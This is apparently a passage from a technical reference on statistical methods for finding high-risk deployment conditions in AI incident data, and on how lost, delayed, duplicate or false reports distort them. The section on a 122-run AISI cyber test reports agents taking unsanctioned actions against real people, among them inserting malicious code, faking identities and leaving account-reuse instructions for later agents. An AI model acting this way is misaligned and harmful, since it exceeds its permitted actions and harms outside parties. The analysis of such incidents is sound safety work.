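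PRIM did better when the box was small and away from the edges of the range. When a box in the middle of the range held 5% of 250 observations and its average was two standard deviations above the rest, PRIM reported a subgroup in 90% of runs, while a pruned CART tree did so in only 20%. PRIM also tended to do better when there were two boxes away from the edges. CART was more accurate when a single box held 20% or 40% of the data, unless the difference in averages was small. It also did better when a small box lay at the edge of the range, where a tree needs fewer splits to isolate it.

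These results somewhat overstate how well PRIM would work on incident data, because both versions used a figure that an analyst would not know. One was given the true size of the region, and the other looked for an average of at least 2, which was exactly right in the 5% case above.

PRIM can also find the combination that CART missed in the previous section, where version 1 on Linux and version 2 on Windows had high rates but no single condition did. To find it, PRIM must keep peeling even when the first peel brings no improvement. Ott and Hapfelmeier's version does this because it stops only at a minimum size. The version in *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) stops as soon as no peel improves the box, so it would stop before the first peel.

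On real data, the two methods may simply make different trade-offs. Ott and Hapfelmeier applied both to 768 women, 268 of whom had tested positive for diabetes. CART's highest-rate leaf used two conditions, high glucose and high body mass index, and contained 92 women, 87% of them positive. A PRIM box chosen to be at least 80% positive contained 140 women but needed limits on five variables. By these figures, CART captured about 30% of all the positive women and PRIM about 42%. PRIM also required that body mass index not be missing. In incident data, such a condition may describe how well people keep records.

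Both methods cut along one condition at a time, so they approximate a diagonal boundary with steps. ter Horst and colleagues tested a tree that can make slanted cuts and found it did not outperform PRIM or CART. Its rules are also harder to apply, because a policy like "restrict runs where 0.6 times task length plus 1.2 times the number of tools exceeds 9" is difficult to explain. An analyst can reasonably start with a tree and add PRIM if some conditions are numerical or if cross-validation prunes away every split.

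### Scan statistics

The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed his scan statistic to find disease clusters on maps. It moves a window over the map, varies the window's size, and compares the cases inside with the number expected from the population there. *Detecting cancer clusters in a regional population with local cluster tests* used circles containing up to half the population at risk. For AI incidents, the window can be a combination of deployment conditions instead of a circle, with the population counted in runs rather than people.

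Let E_R be the number of incidents expected in region R at the overall rate. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares a model with one rate inside the region and another outside with a model that has the same rate everywhere:

LLR(R) = C_R ln(C_R / E_R) + (C − C_R) ln[(C − C_R) / (C − E_R)] if C_R > E_R, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-developer example, open runs without approval had 160 incidents where 34 were expected, and all other runs had 180 where 306 were expected. The score is

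160 ln(160/34) + 180 ln(180/306) ≈ 152.

This is half the total deviance the tree removed (304.6), because the Poisson gain is twice the same log-likelihood ratio. All open runs together score 60, and developer A's open runs without approval score 67, so the scan picks the same region as the tree.

A scan scores each combination directly, so it doesn't need a good first split. It would find the Linux and Windows pairings one at a time. However, it has to search more regions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions define 800 regions with one or two conditions and another 9,120 with three. A computer can score these quickly, but the number of regions grows rapidly as conditions are added.

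A scan can only find regions of the shapes it searches. Circular windows on maps often include neighbouring areas with ordinary risk. Similarly, a scan restricted to single conditions would report all open runs in the example, although two-thirds of them have the ordinary rate.

Kulldorff and colleagues later adapted the method to hierarchies of categories. The "tree" in this *tree-based scan statistic*, or TreeScan, is a classification that already exists, such as a medical dictionary, and the algorithm doesn't grow it. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of paralytic ileus, a single diagnosis, which belongs to the much larger branch of digestive diseases. A drug might cause one diagnosis or a whole family of them, so the scan scores every level and takes the maximum:

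T = max over all branches G of LLR(G).

Incident databases have similar hierarchies of industries and harm types. Suppose an agent's tasks include deleting, moving and overwriting files, and each of these three tasks has 8 incidents out of 340 in total, where 4 were expected. Each task scores only 1.6, which is unremarkable, but the branch that contains them, "changes to files", has 24 incidents where 12 were expected and scores 4.9. An analysis of only the individual tasks could miss a problem that all three share.

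TreeScan is now well established in drug safety. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* reviews 44 studies and warns that the method is open to confounding, because patients who take a drug may differ from those who don't. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* used another version to look for groups of related SARS-CoV-2 variants in New York City whose share of all cases had recently risen. An analyst could apply this version to categories of incident, but a category's share of reports may rise only because reports in other categories have fallen.

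### Association rules and subgroup discovery

Association rules came from the study of shopping baskets, where "people who buy bread also buy butter" is a typical finding. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome occurs", and three measures describe it. If each row is one run with at most one incident, the measures for "if R, then an incident" are

support = C_R / T, confidence = C_R / T_R, lift = (C_R / T_R) / (C / T).

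For open runs without approval, support is 0.08%. The incident rate, called confidence, is 0.8%, a lift of 4.7 times the average rate.

Rule-mining programs usually discard rules below a minimum support to save time. A minimum of 1% would discard every rule about incidents here, because only 0.17% of runs have an incident. It is better to set the minimum on the region's exposure instead. If the data contain only reports, as in several studies of vehicle crashes, the support of a set of conditions is its share of reports, and the rules have the same limits as severity trees.

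*Subgroup discovery* uses a score that balances a region's size against its rate:

q(R) = (T_R / T)^a × (λ̂_R − λ̂).

With a = 0, size doesn't matter and the region with the highest rate scores highest. With a = 1, the score is called *weighted relative accuracy*, and multiplying it by the total number of runs gives the excess. For open runs without approval in the two-developer example, the excess is 160 − 34 = 126.

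All these scores favour the same region in the two-developer example, but they disagree about the first company in this reference, which had 200 incidents in 100,000 runs:

| Region | Coverage | Incidents per 1,000 runs | Lift | Excess | Scan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, no approval | 6% | 12 | 6 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Internet access, approval | 38% | 4 | 2 | 38 | 19.5 |
| All internet access | 44% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 48 | 29.4 |

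Lift selects the extreme 1% of runs. The excess and the scan score both select all runs with internet access. The scan score measures the strength of evidence for a difference in rates, so a large region with a modest difference can score higher than a small one with a large difference.

### Slice finding

Engineers run much the same search to find where a model makes most of its errors. A *slice* is a group of test cases with something in common. *BehaviorBox* (2025) traces slice finding to work by Chung and colleagues in 2018. Their tool, Slice Finder, searched combinations of recorded features for slices with a large and statistically significant difference in loss, a numerical measure of error. It measured the size of the difference as

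φ = √2 (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the loss, S is the slice and S′ is all other cases.

SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, uses a score with an explicit penalty for small slices:

score(S) = w (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − w)(n / n_S − 1),

where ē_S and ē are the average errors in the slice and overall, n_S and n are the numbers of cases, and w is a weight that the user sets. The weight matters a great deal. If we count an incident as an error in the table above, a weight of 0.95 gives −0.2 for the extreme 1% and 0.9 for all runs with internet access. A weight of 0.98 gives 2.9 and 1.1, which reverses the order. An analyst should therefore report the results for several weights.

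These early tools need someone to have recorded the relevant features. Later methods, such as Domino, instead group cases by learned representations, which place similar images or texts close together. This could help with deployment conditions that appear only in the text of a transcript. The groups can be hard to interpret, though, and much recent work tries to make them clearer:

- *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with slice labels for a few cases and chooses which others to have labelled. It tested the approach on the classification of toxic text.
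- *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with a hypothesis about what causes errors in images and scores how strongly each case matches it. A slice counts as systematic if error rises consistently with the match.
- *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices through concepts that the model itself uses, and offers a criterion for how many slices to report.

The methods also overlap with rule mining. *CASPER* (2026), which chooses slices to retest after a change to a language-model system, describes an earlier tool that searched model predictions and metadata for frequent patterns.

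Slice finding works best on test logs, where an evaluator has checked every case and so knows both the failures and the exposure.

### Why a search finds something

Suppose none of 20 conditions affects the incident rate, and an analyst tests each one at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each of 20 conditions at 0.25% brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. An analyst who also looks at pairs of conditions has 800 regions to test, and would expect about 40 false findings without a correction. Bonferroni would still work, but it is stricter than necessary because tests of overlapping regions tend to succeed or fail together.

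Some searches return a region whatever the data look like. When Ott and Hapfelmeier simulated 250 observations with no subgroup, PRIM set to look for a box of a fixed size found one every time, and so did CART with only a depth limit. Pruned CART, and PRIM with a minimum average, usually found nothing. For PRIM with a minimum average, false alarms rose from about 9% of runs with 250 observations to 16% with 1,000, averaged over the four settings designed for one subgroup. The minimum box size stayed at seven observations, so the larger samples probably contained more small boxes that could have a high average by chance.

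### Testing the whole search

A permutation test measures how good a result the same search would find by chance. For incident data it has four steps:

1. Run the search and record the highest score.
2. Scatter the incidents at random over the runs, so that every run has the same chance of having one.
3. Repeat the whole search on the scattered data and record its highest score.
4. Do this many times, and count how often chance does at least as well as the real data.

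If b of B random datasets have a maximum at least as high as the real dataset's, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1). The cancer study used 9,999 random datasets, so its smallest possible p-value was 0.0001. It needed no further correction for multiple testing, because it searched each random dataset in the same way as the real one.

Step 3 has to include every choice the analyst made after looking at the data. If the analyst tried three minimum box sizes and kept the best result, the test has to do the same on the random data. Scoring only the winning region there would leave out the search and make the p-value far too small.

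In the two-developer example, three yes-or-no conditions define 26 regions. A rough calculation with the Bonferroni correction gives a less than 5% probability of a score above about 4.2 occurring by chance. With the 800 regions from 20 conditions, the threshold rises only to about 7.4. The observed score of 152 is far above both thresholds.

A region can have a significant score even if only part of it has a high rate. In the example, the region of all runs without approval scores 42, but only because it includes the runs in open set-ups. In closed set-ups, runs without approval have no higher rate than other runs. To check whether a second region adds anything, the analyst can generate random data in which the first region keeps its high rate and all other runs share one lower rate. In such data, a score of 42 would not be unusual.

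### Inflated rates and separate samples

As with a tree's top leaf, the search tends to overstate the rate of the region it selects, even if that rate really is high. Suppose 20 set-ups have 5,000 runs each and the same true rate of 2 incidents per thousand runs. Each should have about 10 incidents, but the counts vary by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be about 16 on average. That set-up would appear to have a rate of just over 3 per thousand, which would probably fall back to about 2 the next year. A company that had added a safeguard in between might credit it with the fall.

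The usual remedy is to find the region in one part of the data and estimate its rate in another, which statisticians call *honest estimation*. The second part is not used to choose the region, so the search does not inflate the rate estimated there. For the same reason, Ott and Hapfelmeier measured accuracy on 10,000 fresh observations rather than on the data the methods had searched.

Estimating the rate from only half the data makes the estimate less precise. If the analyst splits the two-developer data in half, the second half has about 80 incidents in 10,000 open runs without approval. The 95% confidence interval is 6.3 to 10 per thousand, which is precise enough for most decisions. For the first company's runs with internet access and no approval, half the data would contain about 6 incidents in 500 runs, and the interval would be about 4 to 26 per thousand. With so few incidents, it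 may be better to search all the data now and estimate the rate from future runs.

The two parts also have to be independent. If many incidents had the same cause, a random split would put about half of them in each part, and the second part would seem to confirm the first. Assigning each week, customer or software release entirely to one part avoids this.

### Stability

A region can pass a significance test while its boundaries remain uncertain. The analyst can check the boundaries with the *bootstrap*, which creates new datasets of the same size by drawing rows at random from the original, with replacement, so that some rows appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst runs the search on many such datasets and counts how often each condition, or each set-up, is part of the region the search selects. If "no approval" appears in 95% of the results and "task longer than 40 minutes"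 in 30%, the approval condition deserves more confidence.

Ott and Hapfelmeier counted conditions in a similar way in a study of 17,260 male British civil servants. They ran PRIM on bootstrap samples with different slice sizes and discarded any box that was smaller than another box and also had a lower death rate than it. Of the remaining boxes, 99% had a lower limit on age, 80% on blood pressure, 31% on cholesterol and 17% on cigarettes smoked. An earlier analysis they cite linked smoking to deaths from heart disease, so a condition can matter even if it seldom appears in the boxes.

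Stability across bootstrap datasets is not evidence that incidents are reported evenly. If one operator reports a far larger share of its incidents than another, nearly every bootstrap dataset will contain the same difference.

### Clustered incidents: the 122-run test

Like the Poisson deviance, the Poisson scores above assume that incidents are independent. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how much this assumption matters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber security challenge 122 times in July 2026 with AI agents using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved.

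Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs.

If 19 independent actions had fallen at random on the 122 runs, they would have affected about 18 runs, but they affected 10. The difference between models explains only part of this gap. Seventeen actions scattered at random over Mythos 5's runs would have affected about 14 of them, but 9 were affected. An agent that had taken one such action was evidently more likely to take another, so the Poisson model doesn't fit.

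Counting actions, the scan score for Mythos 5 is 12.2. Counting affected runs instead allows for repeated actions within a run. This calls for the Bernoulli version of the scan, for yes-or-no outcomes, which *Space-Time Cluster's Detection and Geographical Weighted Regression Analysis of COVID-19 Mortality* sets out. If n of m runs are affected, define

ℓ(n, m) = n ln(n / m) + (m − n) ln[(m − n) / m].

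The score is then ℓ inside the region plus ℓ outside it, minus ℓ for all runs together:

ℓ(9, 43) + ℓ(1, 79) − ℓ(10, 122) ≈ 7.2.

That is much lower than 12.2 but still strong evidence if the runs were independent. If the ten affected runs were shuffled at random among all 122, nine or more would fall to Mythos 5 only about 3 times in 10,000. Any of the seven models could have come out worst, so we multiply by seven, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

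The runs were not independent either. AISI states that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. An agent also left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. If all nine Mythos 5 runs had a common origin, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had one independent event, which is no evidence of a difference between them. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the nine runs would have gone wrong without the others.

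A statistical model can't settle whether runs influenced each other. *A tree-based scan statistic for zero-inflated count data* adapts TreeScan to data with more zeros than a Poisson model predicts, which is relevant here because 112 runs in this test had no incidents, but it still treats the runs as separate. The analyst has to read the transcripts, group the runs that influenced each other, and shuffle the groups as units. A company with a long incident history can also run the search on past periods when nothing unusual was happening and see how high the scores went. Those periods contain ordinary clustering, which randomly scattered incidents lack.

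In every run of the test, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A search can't separate runs on a condition they all share, so these data also can't show how much either choice contributed to the unsanctioned actions. The task prompt did vary, and in some runs a mistake in it led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks this mistake contributed, but it also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

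## How lost reports change the partition

Trees, box searches and scans all start from the number of incidents in each group. If an analyst gives them report counts instead, they still return a partition, but each group's rate is its incident rate multiplied by the chance that an incident reaches the data. A condition can raise this rate because systems fail more often under it or because people report a larger share of incidents, and the reports look the same either way.

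### Why reports identify only a product

Take a group of runs with exposure t and incident rate λ. The number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and each incident independently produces a report with probability π. For the data to contain m reports, some number n of incidents must occur, with n at least m, and exactly m of them must produce a report:

P(m) = Σ [e^(−λt) (λt)^n / n!] × [n! / (m! (n − m)!)] π^m (1 − π)^(n − m), summed over n ≥ m.

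The two factors n! cancel. Writing k = n − m for the number of unreported incidents gives

P(m) = [e^(−λt) (πλt)^m / m!] × Σ [(1 − π)λt]^k / k!, summed over k ≥ 0.

The last sum equals e^((1 − π)λt), so

P(m) = e^(−πλt) (πλt)^m / m!.

This is again a Poisson distribution, with mean πλt. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used this result to study tuberculosis in Brazil. They add that negative binomial counts, which allow for clusters, shrink in the same way.

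The reporting probability π and the incident rate λ appear only as a product, so data on reports and exposure can't separate them. Eight reports in 10,000 runs fit a rate of 0.8 per thousand with full reporting, 8 per thousand with 10% reporting, or 80 per thousand with 1% reporting. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the product more precise. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that full reporting is always one valid solution. Using an ordinary tree means assuming full reporting. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) extends the point to over-reporting, where infinitely many pairs of true count and bias again fit one observed count.

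Deployment conditions help less than one might hope. Stoner and colleagues warn that their model can't tell by itself whether a condition affects the number of cases or the reporting of them, so the analyst has to decide. Brennan and colleagues discuss an identity that makes the ambiguity worse. In the standard model, the incident rate is e^a and the reporting probability is e^b / (1 + e^b), where a and b depend on the conditions. But

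e^a × e^b / (1 + e^b) = e^(a + b) × e^(−b) / (1 + e^(−b)).

As b rises, reporting improves on the left side, while on the right side reporting gets worse and incidents become more frequent. With e^a = 1 and e^b = 4, the left side describes 1 incident per thousand runs with 80% reporting, and the right side describes 4 per thousand with 20% reporting. Both predict 0.8 reports per thousand runs.

Even an analyst who knows which conditions affect reporting may learn little about their effects. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations with one condition that affected only the event rate and another that affected only reporting, and specified in the model which was which. They repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. The 95% interval for the effect on reporting included zero no matter how strong the true effect was, so the results didn't show whether the condition raised or lowered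 reporting. More observations would narrow the interval. A tree doesn't distinguish conditions that affect the event rate from those that affect reporting.

For a split into a left and a right side, the result is

ratio of reported rates = (λ_L / λ_R) × (π_L / π_R),

where π_L and π_R are the shares of each side's incidents that reach the data. A threefold difference in reporting produces the same gain as a threefold difference in safety. A permutation test won't expose the error, because it tests whether reports are spread evenly over the runs, and uneven reporting makes them uneven.

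### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The examples here are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | How an incident can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is detectable | An agent deletes a file that nobody opens again |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | Staff blame the network |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The system overwrites its logs after 30 days |
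| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company settles with the customer in private |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the event |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The agent's own safeguard stopped it in time |

The reporting probability π is the product of six probabilities, one for each filter, counting only incidents that passed the earlier filters. If each probability is 90%, 53% of incidents reach the database. If each is 80%, 26% do. A tree would therefore show the first operator with about twice the incident rate of the second, even if their systems were equally safe.

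Mengesha and colleagues give examples of incidents that are likely and unlikely to be reported. An American chatbot that produces a shocking answer is likely to enter a database, because the answer spreads on social media and the company makes a statement. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't, because no victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. A tree that splits on country, language or type of system can easily separate these two kinds of incident and make a difference in reporting look like a difference in risk.

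Reports can also be lost at different stages but leave the same low count. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes two examples in police data from Kensington. Police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. The study combines the two stages into a single reporting rate because researchers can rarely get separate figures from the police. Analysts of AI incidents usually have to do the same, although persuading people to report incidents and persuading editors to accept the reports are different tasks.

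### Uniform loss

If the reporting rate π is the same everywhere, every expected gain shrinks in proportion to it. In the example with developers A and B, a 10% reporting rate would reduce the 340 incidents to 34 reports. The gain from splitting on internet access would fall from 120.8 to 12.1 and the gain from approval from 84.3 to 8.4, while the gain from developer would stay at zero. The tree would make the same first split on average, and open runs without approval would still account for 47% of the data.

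Lost reports make the estimated rate less precise. Those runs would have 16 reports instead of 160, which widens the 95% margin of error on their rate from about 15% to about 50%. With 2% reporting, the region's scan score would drop from 152 to about 3. The region would still exist, but a search couldn't distinguish it from noise because the score needed to rule out chance in that example is 4.2.

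Losing the same share of reports from every group doesn't distort comparisons between groups, but it makes every absolute figure too low. If only 10% of incidents are reported, the 140 incidents that approval could have prevented would look like 14, and a worthwhile safeguard might seem to prevent too few incidents to justify using it.

### Loss that depends on the reporter

Now let developer A report 80% of its incidents and B 10%, with the true rates unchanged.

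| Set-up | Incidents per 1,000 runs | A's reports per 1,000 runs | B's reports per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no approval | 8 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| All others | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B's most dangerous set-up now has the same reported rate as A's safe ones. Splitting on developer, which gained nothing with complete data, now gains 105.4, compared with 54.3 for internet access and 37.9 for approval. The tree therefore splits on developer first, and A appears eight times as dangerous as B.

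Pruning makes this worse. Further splits can reduce deviance by 121.8 in A's branch but by only 15.2 in B's, because B supplied just 17 reports. With a penalty of 10 per leaf, pruning keeps A's two further splits and removes B's. The finished tree has one high-rate leaf, A's open runs without approval, which contains 42% of all reports but only 24% of the incidents. B's open runs without approval contain another 24% of the incidents, but the tree has merged them into its safest leaf, so a regulator who followed it would inspect A, the developer that reports well.

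Within each developer, the dangerous set-up still has eight times the rate of the others. So when loss depends only on the reporter, comparisons within one reporter's data remain accurate, but making them requires a record of who filed each report. Without that record, differences in reporting can look like effects of whatever conditions the reporters differ on. Suppose every set-up has a true rate of 1 incident per thousand runs, but 90% of A's runs are open and 90% of B's are closed. If each developer has 100,000 runs, the open runs produce 73 reports and the closed runs 17. Internet access has no effect in this example, yet it seems to make the agent more than four times as dangerous.

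American crash data can have this problem because companies have to report a crash only if they hear about it, and companies with connected cars hear about more crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that even an owner who tells the manufacturer about a crash may not mention that the driver assistance was on.

Connected cars don't guarantee a report, either. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed its data collection programme to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Consumer Reports proposed requiring manufacturers to identify crashes if they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice (*Agency Information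 Collection Activities*, 2026), so a company that monitors its cars less closely can lawfully report fewer crashes.

Reporting rates can also differ widely within a single city. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports about street trees in New York. People in downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of people in Queens, even after the analysis adjusted for the kind of problem.

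Differences in reporting rates distort the record of brief incidents most. If reports of a problem arrive at an average of r per day and the problem lasts T days, the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−rT). Tripling r from 0.1 to 0.3 raises that chance from 18% to 45% for a problem that lasts two days, but only from 95% to nearly 100% for one that lasts 30 days. If an agent posts a wrong price on a website for an afternoon, the error is recorded only if someone notices it quickly, but almost any group of customers will notice a price that stays wrong for a month.

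### Loss that depends on the condition

Suppose instead that both developers report 10% of incidents in open runs without approval and 80% elsewhere. The dangerous set-up then has 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 reports per thousand runs, and the others have 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The 160 reports are spread evenly across the 200,000 runs, so every split has a gain of zero and the tree stops at the root. The dangerous set-up accounts for 47% of the incidents but only 10% of the reports, the same as its share of the runs.

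The direct searches also fail. PRIM cannot raise the rate by removing any slice, and the scan score is zero for every region. If only 5% of incidents in the dangerous set-up were reported, the methods would find a region, but open runs without approval would look like the safest in the data, with half the rate of the rest.

When loss depends on the reporter, the true pattern is still visible inside each developer's data. Here the reports show no sign of a problem, and splitting them by developer doesn't help, because both developers lose the same incidents. *Selective disclosure* can cause this kind of loss if companies withhold incidents that would make a product they want to sell look bad. It can also happen without any intent to hide incidents. A person who approves an agent's actions also witnesses them, so removing that person may both increase incidents and reduce the number that anyone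 notices.

Even a milder version of the witness effect can mislead the company. If people report 80% of incidents in approved runs and 40% in all unapproved runs, open runs without approval still stand out, with 3.2 reports per thousand. But among closed runs, where approval has no true effect, the approved ones have 0.8 reports per thousand and the unapproved ones 0.4. Splitting closed runs on approval gains 9.2, well above what chance usually produces for a single yes-or-no condition. The company would conclude that approval doubles the risk of closed runs, and might remove approval from them.

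### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold removes mild incidents, so it acts on any condition that changes severity. Suppose two set-ups have the same incident rate, and the severity of their incidents follows an exponential distribution, in which mild events are common and severe ones progressively rarer. The mean severity is 1 in one set-up and 2 in the other. With a threshold of 3, the shares of incidents that qualify are

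e^(−3/1) = 5.0% and e^(−3/2) = 22.3%.

The set-up with more severe incidents produces 4.5 times as many reports. A tree would assign it 4.5 times the incident rate of the milder set-up, although the two rates are equal. Even if the milder set-up had four times as many incidents, it would produce slightly fewer reports. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the ratio from 4.5 to 12, so a stricter rule widens the apparent difference and leaves less data.

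These results correctly show where incidents above the threshold happen, but they mislead an analyst who wants to find where the system fails. Mild failures are often the more useful warning, because whether a failure injures someone can depend on who was nearby.

Reporting thresholds can also differ between groups in the same file. In NHTSA's crash data, a tow-away triggers a report for a car with an automated driving system, but a tow-away alone no longer triggers one for a Level 2 car. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised this change. Companies must also file monthly reports on less serious crashes of automated cars, but not of Level 2 cars. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated cars, nearly half of them (2,615) monthly reports, and 3,704 on Level 2 cars. The agency says that it did not design the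 programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

The wording of a reporting threshold can create splits on less obvious conditions. A minor crash of an automated car requires a report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit something. NHTSA chose these limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. A tree that includes the car's movement before the crash will show fewer reports for stationary cars, partly because of this rule. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the previous version of the order required reports on all crashes of automated cars, so a split at June 2025, when the new version took effect, may be due only to the rule change.

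Severity can affect reporting even without a written threshold. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers reported hazardous tree problems at substantially higher rates than other problems. Here the probability of reporting rises gradually with severity instead of jumping at a limit, but conditions with severe outcomes are still overrepresented in the reports, as they are under a written threshold.

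### Delay

Late reports count as missing until they arrive, so the most recent conditions look safest. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of d months. Of the incidents in the last w months, the share already in the data is

1 − (d / w)(1 − e^(−w/d)).

If version 2 of an agent replaced version 1 three months ago, after version 1 had run for a year, and reports arrive three months late on average, the data contain 37% of version 2's incidents and 91% of version 1's. If both versions have the same true incident rate, version 2's rate appears 60% lower. Even if version 2's true rate were twice as high, it would appear about 19% lower. The same applies to a new market, customer or safeguard, and the apparent improvement fades as the reports come in.

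Some reporters also take longer than others. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, the average wait for a first report is 1/r, so a neighbourhood that reports at three times the rate waits a third as long. NHTSA's reporting deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash. For Ford's two fatal crashes, the reporting period would have started two weeks after one crash and a month after the other.

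Reporting deadlines that depend on severity also distort the partition. A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it, but it has until the 15th of the following month to report a minor crash of an automated car. A file that ends on 15 May will contain most of the serious crashes that companies learned of in early May and few of the minor ones. A severity tree that uses the month as a condition could then separate May as a month with more severe crashes, even if severity had not changed.

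### Duplicates and false reports

Duplicate reports multiply the count. If each incident that reaches the data produces an average of r̄ rows, the expected number of rows is r̄πλt, and a tree can split on differences in r̄ as easily as on differences in π. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had 4,743 reports in total and between 1 and 58 each.

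The number of duplicate reports can also depend on a deployment condition. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade association of carmakers, complained that NHTSA's original order could produce four reports on one crash, from the carmaker and the suppliers of its camera, radar and processors. A company that made all its own parts would file one. A tree fitted to the raw reports could therefore have made cars with outside suppliers appear to crash four times as often. Since 2025, only one company generally has to report each crash, unless others have different information. NHTSA also publishes an identifier that links reports on the same crash, but warns that it may be missing or wrong if the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong.

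Lost reports weaken the evidence for a split, while duplicate reports and clustered incidents make it look stronger than it is. Duplicates have this effect even if every incident appears the same number of times.

Some reports describe events that didn't happen, or that didn't involve AI. NHTSA requires companies to report alleged crashes before verifying them, because it wants the evidence while it is fresh. If false reports arrive at a rate φ per run, the expected count is (πλ + φ)t. In the example where B reports 10% of its incidents, a φ of 0.1 per thousand runs raises B's rates from 0.8 and 0.1 per thousand to 0.9 and 0.2, so the ratio between its dangerous and safe set-ups falls from 8 to 4.5. False reports can therefore distort comparisons even within one reporter. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) gives each group its own rates of true and false reporting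 and notes that analysts can't estimate these directly from the reports.

### Missing and withheld fields

A report with a blank field becomes a lost report if the analyst drops incomplete rows. In the two-developer example, suppose that every incident is reported, but the approval field is blank in 60% of reports on open runs without approval and in 10% of all others. This could happen if the form asks for the approver's name and staff skip the question when there was no approver. Dropping the blanks lowers the rate from 8 to 3.2 per thousand in open runs without approval and from 1 to 0.9 in open runs with approval, so the ratio between them falls from 8 to about 3.6.

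Dividing the blank reports between the two groups in proportion to their complete reports restores the total, but the ratio stays at 3.6. This method assumes blanks are equally common in both groups.

Treating "unknown" as its own value has a different drawback, because it may stand for a particular kind of incident. Richards and colleagues found that most incidents in the AI Incident Database with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, so a tree that isolated "developer unknown" would mostly be isolating deepfakes. In crash data, "unknown" may instead reflect how the company learned of the crash. Telemetry can show at once that an air bag went off, but not what the road surface was like or whether everyone wore a seat belt. Companies must update a report if new information reaches them, but NHTSA doesn't require them to look for it.

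Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An analyst looking for high-risk conditions would want all three. If one company withholds the version and another publishes it, a tree can find a faulty version only at the company that published it.

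### When inspectors follow the reports

People often use a partition to decide where to look next, and looking harder raises π. Suppose two sites each have 100 incidents a year. Staff report 20% of them on average, but by chance one site has 22 reports and the other 18. Splitting on site gains only 0.4, which is no evidence that the sites differ. The company still sends its ten inspectors to the site with more reports, and each finds five incidents that nobody had reported. The next year's expected counts are 70 and 20, which give a gain of 29.4. An analyst who didn't know about the inspections would think this strongly confirmed the first year's result, and the inspectors would stay at that site.

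The loop is weaker if the company divides its inspectors in proportion to reports. The first site then gets 55% of the inspectors, and the expected counts are 47.5 reports at the first site and 42.5 at the second. The first site's share of reports falls to 53% and moves back towards half in later years, because staff keep reporting equally at both sites. If inspections were the only source of reports, its share would stay at 55%, and later data would not correct the original chance imbalance.

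Liu and colleagues note that in predictive policing, arrest data may mix past policing patterns with true crime rates. Stoner and colleagues report a related problem in Brazil, where active searches for tuberculosis, especially among homeless people and prisoners, depend on local resources. Detection rates therefore vary with a municipality's social conditions and management. The cluster of Kosovo entries in the AI Incident Database came about in a similar way.

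The same process can make a successful safeguard look like a failure. Suppose a company adds an approval step to a dangerous set-up and halves its incident rate. The approvers also notice more of what goes wrong, so the probability that an incident is reported rises from 20% to 60%, and reports from that set-up increase by 50%.

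## Which AI incidents go unreported or undisclosed

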